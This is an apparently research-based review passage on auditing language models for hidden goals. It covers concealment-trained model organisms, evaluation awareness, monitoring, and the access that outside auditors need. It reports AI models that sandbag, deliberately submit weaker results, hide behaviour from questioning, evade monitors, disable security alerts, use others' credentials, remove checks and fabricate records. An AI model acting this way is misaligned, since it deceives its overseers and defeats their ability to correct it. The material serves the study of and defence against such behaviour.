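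This training stopped the models from talking about their behaviour but did not stop the behaviour. Ordinary chat therefore reliably exposed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because a model that treats every user this way also treats the auditor this way. It often missed behaviours that needed a trigger, such as the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff. AISI's sandbagging models were harder to catch by prompting, partly because they hid an ability, and a model can hide an ability by not using it.

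The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model with ordinary chat and usually one extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor did 16 runs per model with each set of tools, so the comparison between tools is fairly precise.

The success rates are less informative about how well the agent would do in a real audit, because the researchers told it that each model had a planted behaviour. None of the 56 models was benign, so the results give no false positive rate. Even a successful run could leave an auditor with nine wrong suspicions to check.

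### What helped the agent

The three best tools had a second model write batches of prompts. One tool prefilled the target's answers, one had the target write the user's messages, and one had it continue plain text with no chat format. When the agent had to write its own inputs for the same three methods, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs, slightly less often than with chat alone, so the whole improvement came from the second model.

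User persona sampling was especially good at exposing the favouritism towards Anthropic's staff. When the target wrote messages as a user, it often introduced itself as an Anthropic researcher, because its training transcripts contained so many of them. The agent then compared how the target treated users from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs on the version trained on transcripts with weaker concealment. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

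White-box tools did help with a model that expressed scepticism about AI regulation. Using chat alone, the agent exposed this scepticism in only one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because the tool showed active features related to AI governance and this led the agent to ask about specific laws. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, the agent succeeded in 14 runs. Two of the batch prompting tools each led to success in 15.

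Whether white-box tools helped overall depended on how the target had learned to hide its behaviour. The table shows the change in the agent's success rate compared with chat alone, averaged across five white-box tools.

| Behaviour learned from | Concealment training | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Transcripts | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
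| Transcripts | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The best black-box tool, text completion in batches, was just as uneven. On models trained on documents, it identified the behaviour in 87% of runs with the weaker concealment and 83% with the stronger. Its overall rate was 58%, so it must have averaged only about 31% on models trained on transcripts. The gap makes sense because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour will tend to write more of them when it continues plain text. On models trained on transcripts with the stronger concealment, no tool of either kind improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve made the agent less successful.

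### Why a useful tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this test still failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three reasons for it.

The agent never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could prefill the target's response, it often supplied an opening that the target would probably have written anyway.

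Tools could also distract the agent. In some runs, it could read transcripts from Petri, the automated auditing tool, whose standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. In these runs, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of them it tested ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation. It more often found a model that agrees with users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17) but less often found one that withholds information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60).

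Steering the target's activations towards honesty was the most harmful distraction. Steered models often reported faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

Even good evidence was hard for the agent to interpret. One target cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the known tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries correctly described another target becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

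A more capable agent might narrow this gap. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and the researchers expect the choice of supporting software to matter less as agents improve. The results therefore show how the tools compare when this agent uses them, and the ranking might differ for an expert with enough time.

### What concealment training covers

Across the three studies, prompting worked best in situations that concealment training had not covered. Anthropic's model refused to discuss its objective as the assistant, but produced revealing questions about it when writing as the user. The models that hid an instruction or the user's gender had learned to deny their secret at the start of a reply, but stopped when the auditor wrote the start for them. The model with the secret word had learned to avoid the word itself, so changing roles made little difference.

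A developer who expected these methods could train a model against them. Sheshadri and colleagues did this to some extent, since their automated attacker sometimes prefilled the answers. The stronger form of training produced the models hardest to audit. A method's success against one hidden behaviour is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a model trained against it.

Audits are much easier when a model does not try to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's usual procedure on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. Testing two benign models gives little information about false alarms, because a procedure that wrongly flagged three quarters of harmless models would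 still clear both about 6% of the time.

### Whether planted behaviours are easier to find

Researchers usually create a model organism by training a finished model on a few thousand examples of one behaviour. Models acquire most of their natural behaviours from much larger and more varied training. If narrow training leaves unusual traces, an audit tool may detect those traces and seem more useful than it is.

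Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such marks in 33 model organisms. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the differences:

δ̄ⱼ = average of (hⱼ after training − hⱼ before training).

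Here h is the list of activations in the model's middle layer. The web text had nothing to do with the planted behaviour, but for a model trained on false facts about baking, the average difference still translated into tokens such as "culinary". When the researchers added this average difference to the model's activations as it answered unrelated requests, the model wrote about cakes.

An AI investigator given this information identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the model organisms, asking the models only five questions. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, using fifty questions. The white-box tool therefore outperformed prompting on these models, whereas prompting usually did better in the secret-knowledge study and AuditBench.

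The advantage may not carry over to ordinary models. When Minder and colleagues applied the method to the kind of broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, they found few or no traces. They suspect that narrow training causes a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to represent one subject all the time because every example concerns it. In support of this, restoring the original activations along δ̄ made the models worse at predicting their training documents, and made two of the three models tested better at predicting ordinary text.

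The traces also faded when the researchers mixed unrelated text into the training data. Adding one unrelated passage for every ten training documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of each, the investigator could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. The extra text sometimes weakened the planted beliefs as well, particularly in a small Llama model, which may partly explain why the traces faded.

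This problem affected the secret-knowledge study, where a choice about training data that had nothing to do with auditing changed how well the tools appeared to work. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the models that hid a word or the user's gender without mixing in unrelated conversations, and white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. For the final version, the researchers added ten times as much unrelated conversation as secret material.

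AuditBench may still contain some of these traces. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) isolates AuditBench's planted behaviours by keeping only the strongest part of the change in each weight matrix. It uses the same kind of decomposition that Africa and colleagues applied to image adapters. The method relies on the change being concentrated in one direction, which may not happen when a model is trained broadly on many subjects.

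*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* reports that its finetuning method worked on all seven of the smaller AuditBench models that passed its initial screening. The screening kept only models that showed their behaviour strongly, so a faint or accidental tendency might be much harder to bring out with this method.

Black-box tools can benefit from narrow training too. The bias of the model that favoured Anthropic's staff came to light when the model imitated the users in its training transcripts. If a model were trained on millions of varied conversations, those users would be a tiny minority, and a hundred generated messages might not include any. In the auditing game, the small set of documents that explained everything provided a similar shortcut.

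In some respects, however, planted behaviours may be harder to find than accidental ones. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to resist questioning, whereas a model that learns an unwanted behaviour by accident may show it openly and describe it when asked.

### Censorship as a natural test case

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies concealment that auditing researchers did not train into the models themselves. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Alibaba's Qwen3 models often refuse to answer questions about these subjects or make false statements, but they occasionally answer truthfully, which shows that they contain knowledge they usually don't reveal.

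GPT-5.2 generated 960 questions on 12 censored subjects. The researchers selected 100 that the larger of two Qwen3 models answered least accurately, kept 90 of them for the main test, and compiled more than 1,500 facts that good answers might mention. They then compared ways of getting both models to state these facts. The three that worked best were having the model continue plain text instead of a chat, placing other questions with truthful answers before the new question, and training the model further on examples of honesty. These examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so they couldn't have taught the models the missing facts.

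For the smaller model, further training had the largest effect. Across ten answers to each question, the model correctly supplied 26% of the facts before this training and 73% after it. The two prompting methods also worked on three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, without access to their weights.

Some of the rankings from the planted secrets reversed. User persona sampling, the best method in the secret-knowledge study, made the Qwen3 models less honest than plain questioning did. When writing as the user, the smaller model produced messages too short to contain much information. The larger one tended to finish the user's message and then give another censored answer. Placing examples before the question had barely helped with the planted secrets but was among the best methods here. Even conversations on random subjects, placed before the question, made the answers more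 honest, so much of the effect probably came from disrupting the models' tendency to refuse.

White-box tools gave mixed results. Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that a sparse autoencoder was effective at recovering the suppressed facts, because most of its features reflected the words in the text. Probes trained to tell truthful contexts from deceptive ones identified many false answers and took little compute to run, but on the larger model they did worse than asking the censored model itself whether an answer was accurate.

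That question worked best when the researchers presented the answer as another model's. Both Qwen3 models could then judge their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model could. When the researchers instead asked the smaller model whether its last reply had been inaccurate, it reported errors more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones, so an auditor would have done better to ignore these reports than to rely on them.

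These models are a more natural test than the planted secrets, but in some ways an easier one. The researchers favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over questions that the models always refused. They also knew which subjects to ask about and had a list of facts to check the answers against. An auditor who suspects a model is concealing something, but does not know what, would first have to find the subject. Even with these advantages, no method removed every false answer.

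## Safety assessments of frontier models that recognise tests

A developer assessing a new frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, wants to know whether it has goals that its makers did not intend. She has no planted secret to look for or list of suppressed facts to check, and the model may be able to tell her tests from real work. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had this problem when it examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026. According to a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo gave the model's strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

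In April 2026, Anthropic released that model's successor, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of customers. It also explained at length why it thought the model was unlikely to have a dangerous hidden goal.

### What Anthropic concluded about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that the model, working inside the company, does something on its own initiative that makes a later catastrophe more likely. It describes six ways this could happen, including deliberately poor safety research, hidden weaknesses in code and the model copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It considered separately whether the model would attempt this and whether an attempt would succeed. On the first question, it had "moderate confidence" that the model had no unknown inclinations that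 would raise the risk.

The assessment found one worrying behaviour. When Mythos Preview hit a technical obstacle, it occasionally ignored instructions in order to finish the task. In fewer than two completions per million, it was also dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice. Anthropic found no sign that the behaviour served a hidden goal.

The model either had no hidden goal, had one and concealed it, or had one that the tests never brought out.

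Anthropic thought concealment unlikely because Mythos Preview was bad at keeping secrets. In one test, researchers gave the model a password and told it never to reveal the password, which an AI investigator then tried to extract over a long conversation. Like other recent models, it could not protect the password reliably. In other tests, it had to complete a side task without a monitor noticing. It sometimes succeeded even while writing out long reasoning, which no earlier Claude model had done, but its success rate was low.

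But these were also tests, and a model with a hidden goal might have failed them on purpose. Anthropic accepts that such a model could see an advantage in looking bad at secrecy. It considers deliberate failure unlikely, partly because the rise in side-task scores from one model generation to the next looked plausible. On the password test, though, Mythos Preview did worse than the less capable Opus 4.6. In a separate test of research ability, Mythos Preview deliberately submitted one of its weaker results to look less suspicious. Anthropic found only one such transcript.

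To address the third possibility, Anthropic relied mainly on records of the model's real work inside the company. That work probably included opportunities for all six kinds of harm.

### How much a clean assessment is worth

Assessment reliability is the chance that an assessment detects a misaligned goal if the model has one. Let r be the reliability and π the probability of such a goal before the assessment. If the assessment never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains after it finds nothing:

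P(goal | nothing found) = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)].

Suppose 50 out of 1,000 new models have a misaligned goal, so π is 5%. This number and the reliabilities below are invented. An assessment with 80% reliability detects 40 of the 50 and misses ten. The 950 harmless models also get clean results, so ten of the 960 models with clean results, or about 1%, have a misaligned goal. With 20% reliability, the assessment misses 40, so 40 of the 990 models with clean results, or about 4%, have a misaligned goal.

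| Probability before (invented) | After a clean result, 80% reliability | After a clean result, 20% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 16.7% |

Two developers can therefore both put the remaining risk at about 1%, one because a good assessment lowered the estimate from 5%, and the other because the estimate started at 1% and a poor assessment barely changed it. Anyone reading such a claim needs to know how much of it comes from the starting estimate.

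Anthropic describes its starting estimate only as a "moderately strong prior belief" that its training would not produce a model with coherent misaligned goals. Its earlier models had shown no warning signs after release. It had screened its training tasks for any that might reward seeking power, and found nothing concerning when it manually reviewed the highest-scoring ones. When its researchers tried to create misaligned models, small changes to the normal training process did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. Anthropic gives this history less weight than it used to, because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance on its predecessor than earlier models had been on theirs.

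An assessment catches fewer misaligned models if some of them can recognise it. Suppose it catches 80% of misaligned models that can't recognise it and none of those that can. If a quarter of misaligned models can recognise it, it catches only 60% overall, and passing it lowers a model's estimated probability of being misaligned from 5% to only about 2%.

Test recognition can also cause several methods to miss the same misaligned models. Suppose three methods each catch half of all misaligned models. If their misses are independent, one misaligned model in eight escapes all three, and an initial 5% estimate that a model is misaligned falls to 0.7% after it passes them. If the same models escape every method, the estimate falls only to 2.6%, as it would with one method. Adding a fourth behavioural test does little if the model recognises that one too, but evidence from its real work can help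 a great deal.

### The planted model that the audit missed

Anthropic has tested its auditing methods on models with planted flaws in four exercises. In the most recent one, researchers trained a model to start putting bugs into code once it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, which carries notes from one session to the next. The audit missed this behaviour, even though the researchers had not trained the model to deny or disguise it.

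The audit never created the condition that triggered the behaviour, so this failure did not require the model to recognise a test. Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, in which a bad goal influences most of what a model does, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in particular circumstances. It considers its audits more informative about the first kind, which it also regards as more dangerous.

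Anthropic's monitoring caught the harmful behaviour in the model with the planted flaw, and its training checks flagged the data used to train the flaw in. Anthropic argues that if Mythos Preview had the same flaw, the flaw would do no harm in current internal use, because nothing there triggers it. That could change as soon as staff adopt a tool that keeps a memory file.

Anthropic says that its audits succeeded in all earlier exercises, although many of those were easier. Only one used a model that researchers had extensively optimised to hide its flaw. This was the chatbot that gave responses its reward model scored highly, and the team without access to the training data failed to find the flaw. In another exercise, a fully automated audit found seven of ten unusual behaviours that researchers had induced with system prompt instructions. One of the three it missed was a passive form of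 research sandbagging, which looks much like an ordinary lack of ability.

Detecting seven of the ten flaws is compatible with a true detection rate from about 35% to 93%. If the probability of a flaw starts at the invented 5%, a clean result would lower it to between 0.4% and 3.3%. Even that range applies only to flaws like those ten, in an older model that was less able to recognise a test.

### Saying it is a test and acting on it

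Developers mostly count remarks such as "this looks like a test" in a model's reasoning because they are easy to count. But a model may behave the same way after writing such a remark as it would have anyway, or may change its behaviour and not write down why.

Newer models remark more often on being tested, but not always because they recognise more tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Mythos Preview made about 30% more remarks about being tested than Opus 4.6 in automated audits. Anthropic attributed this more to additional refusals and a change in their wording than to a large change in how the model reasons about tests. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports a much sharper increase, from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for experimental models trained by reinforcement learning.

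A model's not mentioning that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't recognised the test. In its research on automated audits, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model didn't mention being tested, but described this precaution as "far from enough". Training can also teach a model not to write down that it recognises a test. Anthropic tries to keep a model's private reasoning hidden from the scoring used in reinforcement learning, but an error exposed Mythos Preview's reasoning to that scoring in 8% of training episodes.

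Researchers have to alter a model's recognition of tests to find out whether it affects behaviour. Anthropic identified patterns in Mythos Preview's activations that are associated with recognising a test, suppressed them and ran its automated audits again. The model became somewhat more likely to follow harmful system prompts and to assist misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

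So the ordinary audits probably made the model look slightly safer on misuse than it was. The result for deception is more reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because suppressing recognition would reveal no deceptive goal if the model had none or if the suppression didn't work properly. Anthropic admits that it has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose misalignment hidden in this way. It also didn't use the method in its most realistic audits.

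Other experiments differ on the size of the effect. Hobbhahn reports that removing models' awareness of the test made them act covertly more often and that adding it made them do so less often. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) inserted or deleted sentences about being tested in the written reasoning of eight open models and found only limited effects. Both results can be right, because deleting a sentence may leave the model's recognition of the test in place, and the researchers studied different models and behaviours.

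Apollo and OpenAI had encountered a related problem when they trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4%, while the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. They thought some of the improvement probably came from the model's greater awareness of being tested. The additional written remarks could explain at most 2.2 of the 12.6 percentage points, even if each had prevented a covert action. Recognition that the model didn't write down might explain more, but it can't be counted from the transcripts.

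### When recognition makes a model look worse

In an OpenAI study, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared a test called "Respecting warnings" with similar situations in real use of Codex, the company's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models in the study respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The usual worry is the opposite, that a model behaves too well in a test.

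The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and, mistakenly, in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

A model's guess about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised the test. When the model correctly guessed that it should respect warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it instead assumed that the test was about resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, it succeeded in 22.8%. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for an attacker's instruction has a reason to ignore it.

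The researchers didn't assign these guesses at random, so the difference may partly reflect the scenarios. A warning that looks like an attack could produce both the wrong guess and the wrong action. The test cases and real cases were also only roughly comparable. Still, the result shows that auditors can't correct a test score simply by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse.

OpenAI uses the term metagaming for this wider habit of reasoning about how someone will grade or supervise a task, whether or not the task is a test. Metagaming increased during some of the reinforcement learning that OpenAI uses to make its models more capable. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, note that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations.

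### Trying to make Petri's audits look real

If models recognise artificial tests, one response is to make the tests more realistic. Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme tried this with Petri, an automated tool in which one language model audits another. They suspected that models recognised the audits partly because a chatbot had written the user's messages.

The researchers built three generators that take a description of a message and write it the way a real user might. Each used a base model, which hasn't yet had chatbot training. The researchers trained two of them further on up to 200,000 real messages with matching descriptions, and gave the third, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, many examples in its prompt instead. All three wrote messages that were much harder to distinguish from real ones than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, an ordinary chatbot.

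The researchers then gave Petri's auditor model access to the Llama generator and ran ten audits on each of five scenarios about sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. A judge model compared each audit with real conversations, one pair at a time, and identified which it rated as the test. The realism score was the share of pairs the judge got wrong, so 50% would mean that it did no better than chance.

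The score for the first message alone rose from 23% to 47%, making the message almost indistinguishable from a real one. The score for whole audits did not improve.

The judge's reasoning suggests why. The judge still noticed that the scenarios were harmful and that the user escalated too neatly towards a crisis. When it mistook a real conversation for the test, it also often mentioned harmful content but rarely an unnatural storyline. Making the storyline more natural is therefore probably a better goal than reducing harmful content, since some real conversations are also about harmful subjects. The researchers concluded that their generator was not yet worth adding to Petri.

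The experiment measured whether a judge could tell an audit from a real conversation when it saw both and knew that one was artificial. A target model sees only one conversation and isn't told whether it is artificial, so it might recognise fewer audits. The experiment didn't measure whether more realistic messages changed the target model's behaviour.

Anthropic made the test environment more realistic in its audits of Mythos Preview. The auditor model could give the target model real tools on isolated computers, copies of Anthropic's own code and, in some cases, sessions that began with real user activity. These changes address more of the problem than better-worded prompts do, but Anthropic had not measured how much realism they added and largely did not rely on them for its conclusions.

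### Evidence from real work

Records of real work are the best way to address test recognition, because they involve no test for the model to recognise. They also support the developers' claim that their evidence comes from independent sources. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test should eventually misbehave in real work if it has the opportunity, but the records will show this only if someone notices.

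Anthropic used another Claude model to monitor much of its internal use of Mythos Preview, and staff reviewed around 50 of the most suspicious records each week. The monitor flagged all three saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues had made. A tester from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then spent three weeks trying to evade the monitor, and the tester's best strategy worked almost every time. Anthropic thinks that Mythos Preview is unlikely to exploit weaknesses it doesn't know about, but concedes that its defences depend significantly on secrecy.

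Anthropic also expects a model that attacks once to attack again, which would give monitors more than one chance. Suppose a model attacks with probability p on each of n independent opportunities. The chance of exactly one attack is

np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is highest when p = 1/n. For large n it is then about 37%. Anthropic points out that, even at this rate, the model will more probably attack either never or at least twice. But that remaining 63% consists of a 37% chance of no attack and a 26% chance of two or more. Among models that attack at all, about 58% would attack only once. The argument is much stronger for a model that attacks more often than this, and it doesn't help with an attack that nobody can undo.

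Real work is also limited as evidence because it may be less varied and extreme than an audit. Anthropic depends on audits to cover unusual situations, where a model is most likely to suspect a test.

### The later risk report

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

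The report also treats evaluation awareness as an unsolved measurement problem. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently, and know more about how staff monitor them, than its researchers believe. The second possibility also weakens the monitoring evidence, which depends on a model not knowing where the gaps are. Anthropic plans to keep making its tests more realistic and to maintain arguments that don't depend on realistic tests, such as those based on monitoring after deployment.

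Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. In its later analysis, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits.

### OpenAI's three approaches

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, describes three kinds of evidence that the company combines.

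OpenAI uses fixed tests for known problems, such as getting around restrictions or misleading users. Because the tasks don't change, it can compare one model with the next and notice when a known problem returns. When models recognise the tests, their scores can be poor estimates of real behaviour but still useful for comparing models. In the study of warnings, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. But a test that looked realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, which makes comparisons between generations less reliable.

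The second is monitoring during training and real use, which has revealed failures that nobody had thought to test for. One agent, for example, switched off security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. In an earlier case, a model designed to work alone for long periods showed unwanted behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen and strengthened its safeguards before letting staff use the model again.

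Monitoring can find only behaviour that users' requests happen to elicit and that the monitor can detect, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. Safeguards that block an action also prevent researchers from seeing what the model would have done next.

OpenAI also replays real conversations with new models, the method that Williams and colleagues used for their forecasts. However, a capable model may still notice that the replay isn't real, because a simulated tool can give an answer that doesn't fit the rest of the session.

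The third is adversarial auditing, in which OpenAI gives AI agents a large computing budget to change tasks and surroundings, watch how a model responds and try again. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data without telling the user. Because the agents search for such behaviour, their findings show what a model can do, but not how often it does it in ordinary use.

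OpenAI wants adversarial auditing to become a core part of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Its post gives examples of what the auditing agents have found, but no detection rate. Without one, readers can't judge how much to trust an audit that finds no problems.

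## What access auditors need beyond prompts

Developers can check their own models using prompts, training records, activations and logs of real work. An outside auditor usually has only black-box access, which means sending prompts through a chat window or an API. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for giving outsiders more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that outsiders often still got only black-box access, and only if the developer agreed. The exceptions included pre-release tests by the US and UK governments' AI institutes and pilots with METR and Apollo Research.

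### What each kind of access permits

Casper and colleagues describe two kinds of access besides black-box and white-box. Grey-box access gives an auditor some internal information, such as token probabilities. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model. The table lists what an auditor might receive in each category.

| What the auditor receives | What she can do with it |
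|---|---|
| Outputs | Run test questions and search for revealing prompts by trial and error |
| Token probabilities | Measure how likely an answer is without waiting for the model to give it |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further to bring out abilities that prompts did not |
| Activations | Train probes and look for signs of what the model represents |
| Gradients | Calculate which changes to an input would make a failure more likely |
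| Weights | Do all of this on her own computers, and copy or alter the model |
| Training data, code and documentation | Trace a fault to its source and design tests that the developer did not run |

An auditor with access to token probabilities can calculate the chance of a particular answer in a single pass, as Jones and colleagues did for their forecasts, instead of sampling thousands of answers. Gradients make searching more efficient. In an image, an auditor can adjust every pixel slightly in the direction that makes a failure more likely. Text is harder because words can't be adjusted slightly, but gradient-based searches still find gibberish-looking prompts that a person would hardly ever think to try. Casper and colleagues point out that many black-box searches are slower imitations of gradient-based search, and that some of the best run a gradient-based search on an open model and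 then try the result on the closed one.

Labels for levels of access are unreliable. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list one form of it as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has the logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but none of the model's internals. Readers therefore learn little from the label "grey-box audit", and Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose exactly what access and methods they used.

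### Whether an auditor needs to know why

Casper and colleagues note that a clean result can't rule out failures. They also argue that a black-box audit can't test a model separately from its filters or reliably explain a decision. Within weeks, a professional auditor replied in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that most of this is not an auditor's job. The auditor argued that an audit should decide whether a system treats people badly, that engineers should find the cause, and that an auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a reason to find fixable ones.

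That reply is persuasive for a system already in use, such as an algorithm that allocates medical care. The blogger audits such systems with all the historical data available, so he or she doesn't need to invent test cases. But an outsider with a chat window doesn't have those records, and nobody has them for a model that hasn't been released. Historical data also can't show how a model responds to a trigger that no user has typed yet.

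In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat black-box access as the minimum auditors need, because it produces concrete evidence about the actual system and works for any design. They also claim that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if the model detects the test and changes its behaviour, or if the developer gives auditors different answers from the ones users get.

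White-box evidence can also be inconclusive. Casper and colleagues describe an auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. They argue that if no classifier can tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, this is stronger evidence against pandering than any set of sample conversations. But the auditor will know only that the classifiers she tried have failed. If one succeeds, she has learned that the activations contain information about the user's politics, and she still has to check whether that information affects the chatbot's answers.

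### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues asked how much each extra level of access is worth, and whether more data or computing power could replace it. They built simulated audits in which a small neural network, the probe, learns to do the auditor's job. They varied three resources:

- ℓ, the level of access, from the model's output alone, through its scores or token probabilities, to its hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output.
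- n, the number of queries or transcripts.
- p, the number of parameters in the probe, which stands for computing power.

For each combination, they recorded P(ℓ, n, p), the best performance of any of their probe designs. A level curve joins combinations with equal performance. If a curve passes through both "high access, little data" and "low access, much data", an auditor can make up for less of one with more of the other.

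They did this for three tasks. In the first, the probe estimated a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups. In the second, it had to detect a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. In the third, it had to detect whether a language model's reply was a lie. The first two tasks used small classifiers with only five input features, and the third used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters.

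| Task and measure | More access | More data | More computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (error) | Falls by 0.01–0.03 | Falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger probes | Falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Dishonest developer (AUROC) | Rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
| Lies (AUROC) | Rises by 0.13 with one hidden layer | Rises by 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | Rises by at most 0.035 |

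Access to hidden layers adds little when an auditor measures the fairness gap, because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs and the main source of error is having too few outputs to average. If the outputs have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of the gap is 0.3 with two queries per group and 0.06 with 50.

If a dishonest developer substitutes a different input, the auditor can't detect it from a plausible yes or no. Probes given only predictions did no better than guessing, however many predictions they were given. Probes given the hidden layers detected the substitution more often, because those layers still carry traces of the input actually used. A developer could fake the hidden layers too, but Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than flipping an answer. The auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to notice.

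For lies, adding one hidden layer to the probes helped more than adding thousands of transcripts. Probes without a hidden layer averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts, while probes with one averaged 0.92 with only 100. Probes with one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts reached 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Mistral's model was an exception, since more data could make up for the missing layers.

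In all of these lies, a system prompt had told the model to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. When Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes on other kinds of lie, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For lies in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data usually made this worse. The probes had probably learned in part to recognise when a model had been told to lie, rather than when it was lying.

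Studies from 2026 suggest that white-box tools can also fail against someone who instructs a model to deceive in a way the tools' makers did not anticipate, or against someone who controls the weights, as AISI found with its fingerprint for image adapters.

Goyal and colleagues' curves can guide negotiations over access but are not yet a standard. Researchers can draw them only for models whose true fairness gap or lies they already know, so a real auditor would have to rely on curves from other models. That is risky because results vary between models. Probes given only the text of replies scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. The curves also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well every combination performs. The experiments left out fine-tuning, training data and auditors who choose each question after reading the last answer. Yet the winning teams in Anthropic's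 game made their breakthrough using training data, and fine-tuning did best in AISI's.

### The layers between auditor and model

An auditor who types into a chatbot is rarely testing the model alone. Other software may add earlier conversations, a system prompt or search results to her message before it reaches the model, and may filter or rewrite the reply. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) calls the combined effect of these components a cascade.

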